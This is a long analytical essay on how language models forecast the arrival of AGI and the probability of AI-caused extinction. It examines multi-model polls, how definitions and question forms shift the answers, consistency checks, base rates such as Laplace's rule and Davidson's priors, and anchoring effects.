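Other Roundtable users have asked five or six models at a time about AGI, usually giving them a list of answers to choose from but no definition of AGI. Most of these sessions were debates, in which each model receives the others' votes and reasons after the first round and can change its vote. The same models appear repeatedly, so their answers can be compared across questions.

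Opper's *In what year does humanity achieve AGI?* offered each year from 2026 to 2030, the 2040s, the 2050s and "never" as options. The only dates in Opper's *When will we have an agi?* were 2030, 2040 and 2050. Opper's *Will AGI be achieved by 2030?* offered four answers ranging from "yes" to "no".

| Model | Fifty-model poll | Single years to 2030, then decades | 2030, 2040 or 2050 | By 2030? |
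|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2032 | 2029 | 2040 | Probably not |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2032 | 2029 | 2030 | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Label unclear | 2029 | 2040 | Probably not |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2032 | 2028 | Not asked | Probably not |
| GLM 5 | 2034 | 2028 | 2040 | Not asked |
| GPT-5 | 2034.5 | 2030 | 2040 | Not asked |

GLM 5's answers to two nearly identical questions differed by twelve years. Four models chose 2028 or 2029 in one debate and "probably not" by 2030 in another. These answers contradict each other, and the list of options seems at least partly responsible. Most of these models favoured the early 2030s in the fifty-model poll, but neither list of dates included that option, so a model with that view had to choose an earlier or later date. The debates also add some noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro first chose 2030 in the debate with three dates, then switched to 2040 after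 reading the other models' arguments.

The remaining polls gave similar results. Opper's *When do you think AGI will be reached* offered single years up to 2030 and "later than 2030", and four of five models chose "later". In a debate about the time horizon to reach AGI, four of six models chose 5–10 years and two chose 10–20. In an Opper debate whose options covered every year from 2027 to 2034, five of six models settled on 2029, even though they could choose the early 2030s this time. The models in that debate first discussed whether earlier AI systems could have foreseen their successors, which may have nudged them towards predicting faster progress.

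All six models in Opper's *When will AGI be achieved?* picked "within 50 years" over "within 10 years". This is less informative than it looks, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 50. But several models treated the options as separate periods and argued that 10 years was too soon.

### 241 models on extinction

Kauk did several things that the Roundtable polls did not. Kauk started with the whole catalogue of OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to models from many developers. Removing duplicates left 344 models. Kauk then went through their descriptions by hand and excluded specialised models, such as those for coding, role-play and image generation. Kauk also excluded models that answered through live web search. This left 241 models from 33 developers, the oldest dating from May 2023.

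The prompt asked for a probability between 0 and 1, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran it five times on each model at every level of reasoning effort the model offers, starting all the runs on 6 November 2026. The 3,330 requests cost about $35 in total. The main comparisons use each model's default setting and average its five runs.

Kauk set the results beside those of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in the 2023 survey:

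| | 241 models | 1,321 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The comparison slightly overstates the models' agreement, because each researcher answered once, while averaging five runs removes some of the random variation in the models' answers. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is still only about a quarter of the researchers' spread.

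The models agreed even more closely on the cause. Kauk gave them four options in random order: malicious use, competitive pressure between developers or countries, accidents in organisations, and loss of control over AI. Models chose loss of control in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%.

Newer models did not give higher or lower probabilities than older ones, but they agreed with each other more. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026, the median release date, and 3.4 points among the rest. Newer models also stated more uncertainty, giving higher upper bounds for their 90% intervals.

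The estimate varied more with price. Kauk used the price of input text as a rough stand-in for capability and found an odds ratio of 1.29 for a tenfold higher price, meaning the odds were 1.29 times as high. At that ratio, an estimate of 10% at one price corresponds to about 12.5% at ten times the price. Across nearly the whole price range, from $0.03 to $16 per million tokens, the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% to 13.2%.

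Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones. After adjusting for price, release date and other differences, the odds ratio was 1.25, which would raise an estimate of 10% to about 12%. The evidence for this difference is weaker, because a joint test of all three regions (the United States, China and elsewhere) fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

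### Why the dates scatter and the probabilities cluster

In relative terms, the models in the two polls agree about as well on AGI dates as on the probability of extinction. Counted from 2026, the middle 90% of AGI dates in the fifty-model poll are 6 to 29 years away, so the upper end is 4.8 times the lower. For Kauk's extinction probabilities, the upper figure of 15.8% is 4.5 times the lower figure of 3.5%, although averaging helped narrow that gap. The models appear to disagree more about AGI partly because dates are measured in years and extinction risk in percentage points.

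Still, the units probably don't explain all of the disagreement. Davide and colleagues asked models for the probability of AGI, and the sixteen answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%. The comparison is rough because those models were older and apparently answered only once, but asking for a percentage clearly doesn't guarantee agreement.

The choice of models matters too. Half of Kauk's models came out in March 2026 or later, whereas the AGI poll took place in the spring and included models that were already several generations behind. The AGI poll's newer models nearly agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM 4.7 and one of the four "Claude Opus 4" answers, which come from four different developers, gave the same three midpoints (2026, 2032 and 2040). GLM 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast even gave the same 90% intervals for weak AGI (2024–2032) and AGI (2027–2045). Four separate calculations would be unlikely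 to match this closely, so overlapping training text is a more natural explanation, although neither poll can confirm it. Agreement of this kind adds much less than it would among independent forecasters, which weakens Wunderlich's argument that agreement among five leading models is a stronger signal than any single answer.

If the models are repeating what people have written, that could also explain why their AGI dates shift between generations while their extinction estimate does not. Published AGI dates moved by more than a decade within about a year, so a model's answer would depend on when its training data ends. Kauk found that release date made no difference to the extinction estimate, which would fit if published opinion on extinction had been more stable. A proper test would compare each model's answers with the forecasts in its training data, which developers rarely disclose.

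The cluster at 10% may also depend on how Kauk asked the question. In Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity*, five of six models chose 10% from a list that also offered 3% and 25%, which matches Kauk's result. But in *What is your p(doom)*, Opper asked specifically about superintelligent AI and described disempowered humans as being like pet cats, and three of five models chose 26–50%. That poll is tiny, but it suggests that different wording could shift the whole cluster, just as the lists of options shifted the AGI dates.

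Both polls hint at a link between a model's capability and its answers. In Kauk's poll, the more expensive models gave higher risk estimates, and in the AGI poll, the larger models tended to give earlier dates. The two results would fit together if models that give earlier dates for powerful AI also give higher estimates of its risk. Many of the same models probably appear in both polls, and Kauk has published each model's answers, so someone could check this by comparing them across the polls.

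## How the definition and the form of the question change the answer

When an edit to an AGI prompt moves the forecast, the edit may have changed the event or only the wording. AGI that must also do a plumber's work is harder to build than AGI that works only on a screen, so a sensible forecaster gives it a lower probability. If only the wording changed, the probability of the event should stay the same. For example, "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2030?" and "Will 2030 end without AGI?" concern the same event, so a forecaster who answers 12% to the first should answer 88% to the second. It can be hard to tell which kind of change an edit has made.

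### Any one of three feats

The 2024 prompt from Davide and colleagues contains a broad definition of AGI, but the outcome depends on any one of three feats: a journalism prize, a cancer treatment or a year running a multinational. A few lines later, the prompt includes the sentence "These conditions must be satisfied by late 2030", which a reader could take to mean that all three are required.

The two readings give wildly different answers. Suppose a model gives the feats chances of 2%, 3% and 5% and treats them as independent. The chance of at least one is

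1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 9.7%

and the chance of all three is

0.02 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.003%

The first figure is about 3,000 times the second. Independence is unrealistic, though, because the same advances in AI would help with all three feats. If instead any system that manages the hardest feat also manages the easier ones, the chances become 5% for at least one and 2% for all three. However the feats are related, the chance of at least one is between 5% and 10%, and the chance of all three is between zero and 2%.

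The more natural reading is that any one feat is enough, and the easiest is probably the journalism prize. The prompt doesn't name a prize, so a small local award would count as much as a Pulitzer. The other two conditions are oddly strict. A system that found a remarkable cancer treatment would fail if its colleagues knew it was an AI. An AI that steered a company well through a recession would probably fail too, because the company has to make record profits.

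No AI system is publicly known to have met the journalism condition by December 2026. The closest case is "Margaux Blanchard", a byline that appeared in many publications and was almost certainly machine-generated, according to a student's essay described by Medill (2026), Northwestern University's journalism school. Editors caught the byline, and the student who wrote the essay won the prize. AI has also featured in a winning entry at the Online Journalism Awards, but their *From iPhone Reviews to JFK* shows that the award went to *The Wall Street Journal* for building AI tools for its readers and reporters.

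A winner might never be discovered, since the condition requires a human pen name. The cancer condition involves the same secrecy, and experts could argue for years about whether a treatment was "unexpected". For the company, outsiders would need to establish that no human had intervened for a whole year. It is therefore hard to rule out that somebody has already met one of the conditions. If so, the correct answer for anyone who reuses the prompt would be 100%.

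### What requiring a robot does to the date

Only some definitions of AGI include physical work. Adding that requirement can only make the date later or leave it unchanged, because AGI then arrives only when the last requirement is met. The date by which there is a 50% chance of meeting every requirement can also be later than the 50% date for any single one. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance of the necessary software by 2030 and a 50% chance of the necessary robots by 2034. If the two are independent and the chance of the software rises to 75% by 2034, the chance of having both by then is 0.75 × 0.50 = 37.5%. The forecaster's 50% date for AGI is therefore later than 2034.

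Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. General AI must, among other things, be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. In July 2026 the median forecasts were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The gap of about three years can't be due only to the robotics requirement, because general AI must also pass a harder Turing test.

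The gap between the two dates has also shrunk quickly. In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, a difference of more than five and a half years. Over the next nine months, the date for weakly general AI barely moved, while the date for general AI moved about two and a half years earlier. A model whose training data ends in 2025 might therefore have learned to add more time for robotics than forecasters now do.

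*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the Metaculus definition of AGI as both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do people's remote jobs might still fail the test because it includes robotics, which lags behind. But the definition doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights, so a system could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

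*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked researchers about "HLMI", as did the surveys by Grace and colleagues, but used it to mean *human-level* machine intelligence. Its definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. That is easier to meet than Grace and colleagues' definition, which covers every task. A model asked for "the HLMI forecast" without a definition could give either forecast, or a blend of the two.

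### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The most striking effect of wording comes from human experts, though it isn't clear whether the two questions describe the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked 1,714 researchers about HLMI and 774 about the "full automation of labor". The HLMI question was about every *task*, while full automation meant that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

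An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to automate once machines can do every task. Yet surveys repeatedly show a gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey in which the 50% points were 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations. In the 2022 survey, they were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

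Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they offer several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question on full automation, people estimated dates for four specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job likely to be among the last to go. Picturing particular jobs may have made the whole thing seem harder.
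- People may have thought that occupations include physical work and tasks don't.
- They may have forecast when employers would actually replace workers, although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood. That would also be a misreading, because both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage.

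The confusion between feasibility and adoption is easy to find elsewhere. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, an assumption that the survey's instructions ruled out. A definition can change in this way when someone summarizes a survey, and language models learn from both the survey and the summary.

The 69-year difference probably has more than one cause. Some respondents may have had a different event in mind, and others may have reacted to the order of the questions. Either possibility is a good reason for someone prompting a model to spell out what counts as AGI, including whether it must be able to do physical work and whether anyone has to be using it.

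### Naming the year or naming the probability

In the other comparison from the same survey, the event is definitely the same. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half their respondents to the fixed-year form, usually with dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half to the fixed-probability form. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years after 2023, in 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached 50% at 34 years, in 2057. The survey assigned the two forms at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the form of the question. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, so it partly reflects a decision about how to ask.

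The researchers treat such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. That seems right, but the survey could still detect a change in opinion from one year to the next, because even the later of the two answers was earlier than the combined answer from 2022, which was 37 years. Someone who asks models the same question in the same form every few months might also learn something from the trend, even if the form affects how early or late the answers are.

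### Do models give coherent answers?

Unlike the survey's respondents, a model that gets two related questions in separate conversations can't remember its first answer when it gives the second. The contradictory answers about AGI by 2030 in the AI Roundtable debates are one example. The more systematic experiments all concern other events.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote groups of logically related questions, put each question to a model separately and used ten rules to check whether the answers were consistent. The table applies four of these rules to AGI. It also gives the failure rates of o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, on two sets of questions about ordinary news events.

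| Rule | What it would require of an AGI forecast | o1-mini's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "AGI by 2030" and "no AGI by 2030" add up to 100% | 52–58% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 53–56% |
| Consequence | AGI by 2035 is at least as likely as AGI by 2030 | 18–27% |
| Conditional | The chance of AGI by 2030, times the chance of a recession by 2035 if that happens, equals the chance of both | 41–66% |

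Small slips don't count as failures. The test imagines a trader who bets against the model and measures the profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. For a question to which the model answers p and its negation, to which it answers q, the profit is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

A pair fails when V reaches about 0.01, which happens if a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to the event not happening, for a total of 110%. The same ten-point error produces a larger V when a probability is near zero, as in many AGI forecasts. If a model gave 2% to AGI by 2030 and 88% to no AGI by 2030, V would be about 0.045, more than four times as large.

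Newer models and web access haven't solved the problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 system with retrieval on questions from May to July 2026. Its squared error on negation pairs averaged 0.047, which corresponds to the two probabilities adding up to roughly 22 points more or less than 100%. Violations were much smaller for nested events, where one event implies the next, as AGI by 2030 implies AGI by 2035. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who asks a model about a series of deadlines.

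Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money from a forecaster whatever happens. They gave the models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. In one especially incoherent case, the answers were 40% for a small loss, 38.33% for a small gain and 81.67% for one or the other, though the first two add up to 78.33%. They also measured how far the probabilities would have to move to become coherent. The average was about 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2.

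They then changed the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Telling it that the user had drunk coffee that morning made its answers less coherent, and so did adding "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", which had one of the largest effects. Prescribing a forecasting procedure also made its answers less coherent, which is a little worrying for elaborate prompts like the one from 2024. The model gave identical answers across five runs 95% of the time, so chance wasn't the main cause. Its answers about a single day's trading two, five or ten years ahead were three to four times as incoherent as those about the next day, although the prompts for the later dates also contained extra instructions.

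Putting all fourteen related questions in the same prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. The model could apparently give consistent answers when the questions appeared together.

This might help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, that most models handle nested and mutually exclusive markets correctly and that their calibration remains stable when the prompt changes. Seeing a market's possible outcomes together should make it easier for a model to keep their probabilities consistent. Calibration is also an average over many questions, so a new wording could raise some answers and lower others without affecting it. When someone asks a single question about AGI, such changes can't average out.

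Coherence is an attractive test for AGI forecasts because nobody has to wait for the outcome. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. They also found that more coherent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores on settled questions, but the correlation depended heavily on the coherence rule. It was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other for the conditional rule, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for negation.

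A forecaster can be coherent but useless, since answering 50% to every question passes both the negation and the paraphrase checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy specific rules, accuracy didn't reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues did better by training a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This cut violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but only by 2.7% without the reasoning. Incoherence is therefore a reason to distrust a model's AGI forecast, but passing these checks is only weak evidence that the forecast is good.

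### Turning a probability into a date

There is a simple check that anyone can run on a model that gives both a probability by some year and a median date. Assume that AGI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the probability of AGI within t years is p, then

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

and the number of years until the chance reaches 50% is

m = t × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

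Take the median answer from the 2024 study, 12.25% by the end of 2030. The prompt was dated 12 July 2024, so t is 6.47 years. The formulas give a yearly chance of about 2% and a wait of 34 years, which puts the median near the end of 2058. The same calculation for some of the study's other answers produces a huge range of dates:

| AGI by the end of 2030 | Chance per year | Implied median |
|---|---|---|
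| 3% (Reka Core) | 0.5% | 2171 |
| 5% (Gemma 2 27B) | 0.8% | 2111 |
| 12.25% (median of sixteen) | 2.0% | 2058 |
| 15% (Llama 3 70B) | 2.5% | 2052 |
| 45% (GPT-4o) | 8.8% | 2032 |

A difference of two percentage points between low probabilities can correspond to a difference of sixty years in the date, so these small gaps deserve more attention than they usually get.

A constant yearly chance fits the human survey rather well, although progress might speed up or stall. The researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the survey, which implies a median of about 2049. Their actual median was 2047. For all occupations, a 10% chance by 2037 implies a median of about 2115, and their median answer was 2116.

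Now suppose a model answers 12.25% by the end of 2030 and, in another conversation, gives 2035 as its median. The chance that AGI hasn't arrived then has to fall from 87.75% at the end of 2030 to 50% at the end of 2035. That requires a yearly chance of arrival of about 11%, more than five times the earlier rate. The two answers are consistent, and a forecaster might have good reason to expect such a jump, for example that AI will be doing most AI research by then. But the model should be able to give such a reason. If it can't, it's more likely that the two forms of the question produced unrelated numbers.

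### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have changed only the definition of AGI in a prompt. The closest is the AI Roundtable poll on Opper's site, which asked each model for the dates of three milestones. A single prompt included all three definitions, so a model could simply put them in order. The poll therefore doesn't show whether a model would have given the same dates if the prompt had included only one definition.

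A proper experiment could use six definitions: the broad one from 2024 on its own, any one of the three feats, all three feats, every task, every occupation, and every task that a person can do at a computer. Each definition would have three equivalent wordings, and each wording would come in a fixed-year and a fixed-probability form. With ten runs of each prompt, that makes 6 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 360 requests per model. Each request would be a separate conversation that includes today's date and no base rate. Kauk's poll on extinction cost about a cent per request, so at that price testing twenty models would cost around $75.

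Some of the results follow from logic. Achieving any one of the three feats must be at least as likely as achieving all three, and doing every computer task must be at least as likely as doing every task of any kind. The main comparison would be between the spread of answers across definitions and the spread across wordings of the same definition. If rewording a definition changed the answers as much as replacing it did, there would be little point in arguing over which definition a model had used.

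Running every prompt a second time with "AGI" replaced by a neutral label such as "event X" would also be useful, because models are trained on many forecasts that use the term "AGI", most of them with a different definition or none. If the six definitions produced similar numbers under "AGI" and very different ones under "event X", the models would be responding mainly to the name.

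## Base rates and other numbers placed in the prompt

The 2024 prompt from Davide and colleagues gave every model a definition of AGI and a starting base rate of 1%. Under Bayes' rule, a different base rate should change the answer by a calculable amount, even though the event being forecast stays the same.

### What the 1% implies

Running Bayes' rule backwards, from the answer to the likelihood ratio, shows how strong a model must have taken its evidence to be. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so for the study's median answer of 12.25%:

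likelihood ratio = (0.1225 / 0.8775) ÷ (0.01 / 0.99) = 13.8

The ratios range from about 3 for Reka Core to 90 for pplx-70b-online, and a ratio of 90 is a strong claim about the state of AI in July 2024.

The models may have assessed the evidence this differently, or they may have picked a number first and fitted the arithmetic to it. Davide and colleagues give pplx-70b-online's estimate in one place as 47.62%, which is exactly what a ratio of 90 produces. That ratio comes from assuming that the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if AGI was coming and a 1% chance if it wasn't. The model seems to have done the calculation, though it had to make up both inputs. Qwen2 and Mixtral answered 15%, which requires a ratio of about 17.5. Few people would choose 17.5 as an input, so the 15% probably came first.

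Phi-3 seems to have done something else. It used a Poisson model, which treats AGI as equally likely to arrive at any moment, and wrote that it assumed "the current base rate remains constant over time". At a steady 1% a year, the chance of AGI within six and a half years is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 6.5) = 6.3%

which is Phi-3's answer. It almost certainly read the 1% as a yearly rate, in which case the base rate settled its forecast entirely.

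A cleaner way to separate the two explanations is to ask a model for the likelihood ratio in a conversation that mentions no base rate, then multiply the prior odds by that ratio by hand. If the result is far from the model's usual answer, the model probably didn't reach that answer through the Bayesian reasoning it gave.

### Where a base rate for AGI could come from

A base rate is normally a frequency, such as the share of sitting presidents who win re-election. Nobody has built AGI, so its frequency is zero. A forecaster who starts from zero can't raise that estimate in response to evidence, because zero odds multiplied by anything are still zero.

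Laplace's rule of succession gets around this. Treat each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first attempt, consider every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt fails too is (n + 1) / (n + 2). The years 1956 to 2023 make 68 failures, so the chance of no AGI in the seven years from 2024 to 2030 is

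(69/70) × (70/71) × … × (75/76) = 69/76 = 90.8%

That leaves 9.2% for AGI, about nine times the figure in the prompt. (After 2026, with four years left, the rule gives 5.3%.)

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson argued that Laplace's rule is far too optimistic. Applied in 1956 with one attempt per year, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with monthly ones.

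Davidson's alternative is to choose the chance of success on the first attempt, using knowledge of how long comparable projects take. Call it 1/N. In the simplest version, after n failed years the chance of AGI in the next k years is

k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. The forecast depends mostly on how long people have been failing when N is small, and mostly on N when N is large, because someone who expected the project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure.

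The table applies the formula to the seven years from 2024 to 2030, with different years for the start of serious attempts.

| Attempts begin | Laplace (1/2) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1956 | 9.2% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 2000 | 21.9% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

There is a case for each of these dates. The industrial revolution was under way by 1800, and computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000. The choice of starting year makes an enormous difference under Laplace's rule, but hardly any if the chance of success on the first attempt is 1/300 or lower.

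The choice of N comes from reference classes, meaning groups of past projects that resemble AGI. Davidson considered four:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. The eleven successes on Davidson's list took a median of 75 years, which suggested anything from 1/300 to 1/50, depending on how one allows for the failures missing from the list.
- Ambitious technologies that scientists are trying to build now. Expecting most of them to succeed soon would be absurd, so the chance for each should be below about 1/100.
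- Inventions that transformed work and society. These are so rare that the chance should be below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year. This class has the best data and the weakest resemblance to AGI.

Davidson put the chance that the first attempt succeeds between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate, while calling all the arguments fairly weak. If each calendar year counts as an attempt, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rises to 8% if attempts are measured by researchers' working years and to 15% if they are measured by growth in computing power, because research effort and computing power were both growing quickly. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

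By this standard, the 1% in the 2024 prompt is on the low side but defensible, because it corresponds to a first-attempt chance of roughly 1/630, which is within Davidson's range. But 4% would also have been defensible, and the prompt gave no reason to prefer either figure.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability, and called the framework useless. In the discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone defended Laplace's rule instead. Davidson argued against it in his reply. Suppose you start 20% confident that AGI is impossible and 80% confident in Laplace's rule. The rule gives early AGI such a high probability that decades of failure almost discredit it. By 2020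 you would be over 90% confident that AGI is impossible, and your chance of AGI by 2036 would be below 2%. A rule that gives early AGI a lower probability is less discredited by the failures, so you would end up with a higher chance of AGI.

More seriously, these figures deliberately leave out what AI systems can already do, a limitation Davidson acknowledges. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed published models of AI timelines using forecasts from around 2022. It put the chance of transformative or general AI by 2050 at 11% according to Davidson's model and 47% according to one based on the computing power needed to match the brain. A forecaster who starts from a base rate of this kind still has to account for the evidence it leaves out.

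### How much the starting point matters

Updating on evidence multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio. If the models in the 2024 study had received a different base rate and kept their implied likelihood ratios, their final odds would have changed by the same factor as their starting odds.

| Base rate | Threefold update (Reka Core) | Fourteenfold (median) | Ninetyfold (pplx-70b-online) |
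|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 8% |
| 1% (as supplied) | 3% | 12% | 48% |
| 1.9% (1956, 1/300) | 6% | 21% | 63% |
| 9.2% (Laplace) | 24% | 58% | 90% |

If the models had started from Laplace's figure, the most cautious one would have ended up at twice the actual median. The median would have passed 50%, and the study's headline would have been that language models rate AGI by 2030 as more likely than not. This assumes the models would have used the figure as Bayes' rule requires, which would need to be tested.

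### Can models use a base rate properly?

Language models can adjust for a base rate when the prompt supplies all the other numbers they need. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested six model setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on problems with known answers. A typical problem gave a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and a test that detects 90% of real cases but also flags 10% of the others. The correct probabilities that a flagged case is real are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%, respectively. Jhang converted the answers and base rates to log-odds and measured the slope of the answers against the base rates. The correct slope is 1, and the models' slopes were close to that when they gave a single direct answer.

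Putting the numbers in a story made the task harder, at least for small models. In a pilot with only four such problems per condition, GPT-4o mini's direct answers were off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 30.

A question about AGI doesn't supply the likelihoods that Bayes' rule needs, and models do much worse when they have to estimate them. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a system that searches the web and revises its probability after each step. On 80 questions about events other than AGI, Murphy compared the system's own revisions with Bayes' rule applied to the same search results. For the Bayesian version, a model rated how typical each set of results would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. The system's own revisions did better, with a Brier score of 0.088 against about 0.117 for the best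 Bayesian version. Asking the model directly for the likelihood ratio worked even worse, because the ratios were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

Part of the problem is that pieces of evidence such as more investment in AI, more computing power and better models overlap, so multiplying a ratio for each counts the shared part several times. Murphy corrected for this by raising the combined ratio to a power, and a power of 0.35 worked best. That value came from other questions and may not suit AGI, but it gives a rough idea of how large the correction could be. It would shrink pplx-70b-online's ratio from 90 to about 5, and its forecast from 47.6% to 4.7%.

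### What instructions about base rates do

The largest experiment on forecasting prompts also concerns events other than AGI. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. They compared a plain prompt with 37 variations on it, several of which match parts of the 2024 AGI prompt. Negative numbers in the table mean better forecasts.

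| Instruction added to the plain prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Guard against anchoring | +0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The two base-rate instructions helped slightly, if at all. Their effects were statistically significant only in a simpler test that didn't account for the same questions and models recurring. The superforecaster role had no measurable effect.

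The Bayesian instruction clearly made forecasts worse in both tests. The harm was also large, given that the models' average scores, between 0.208 and 0.227, were not far below the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Forecasts averaged 19.9 points from 50% with the instruction and 13.4 with the plain prompt, so the models probably became more confident without learning anything. This fits Murphy's results and counts against the ten models in the AGI study that called their method Bayesian.

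In a second round, Schoenegger and colleagues added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried 18 longer prompts, many of which combined earlier ones. None reliably improved the forecasts. One prompt, which told the model to state odds, imagine related events and revise the odds for each, made them worse by 0.023.

These prompts told the models to find a base rate themselves, whereas Davide and colleagues supplied one. Murphy also supplied base rates, for questions about things like share prices and economic statistics, but they made a negligible difference to a system that could look up better data. (Adding the current market price helped a lot, but that is a human forecast.) A search for AGI turns up no such data, so a supplied figure could matter much more.

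### Anchoring

A model's estimate might also move towards a number simply because the number is in the prompt. Psychologists call this anchoring when it happens in people. Someone who has just seen a high number tends to give a higher estimate of something unrelated, even if they know the number was random.

Language models show anchoring too. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers. Numbers in the prompt mostly shifted those probabilities in the expected direction, but the size of the shift varied a lot between models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found a milder effect in reasoning models. None of the remedies it tested removed the effect, but reasoning reduced it the most.

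Jhang asked models to estimate factual quantities and included numbers presented as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. On a scale where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimate moved all the way with it, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low.

Jhang's results do not show that current models are safe from anchors when they forecast AGI. The questions had factual answers, and some of the models already knew too many of them for a fair test. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A model has no known answer to recall when someone asks about AGI by 2030, so one would expect anchors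 to have the most effect on such questions.

### Should a prompt include a base rate?

The argument for including a base rate is that a high estimate then needs justification. An answer that starts from 1% has to include reasons for going to 40%, whereas without a starting point a model can produce a high number from a few impressive stories about AI progress. Including a base rate also makes an assumption visible, so a reader who prefers 4% to 1% can redo the multiplication, which is impossible when the model's starting point is unstated.

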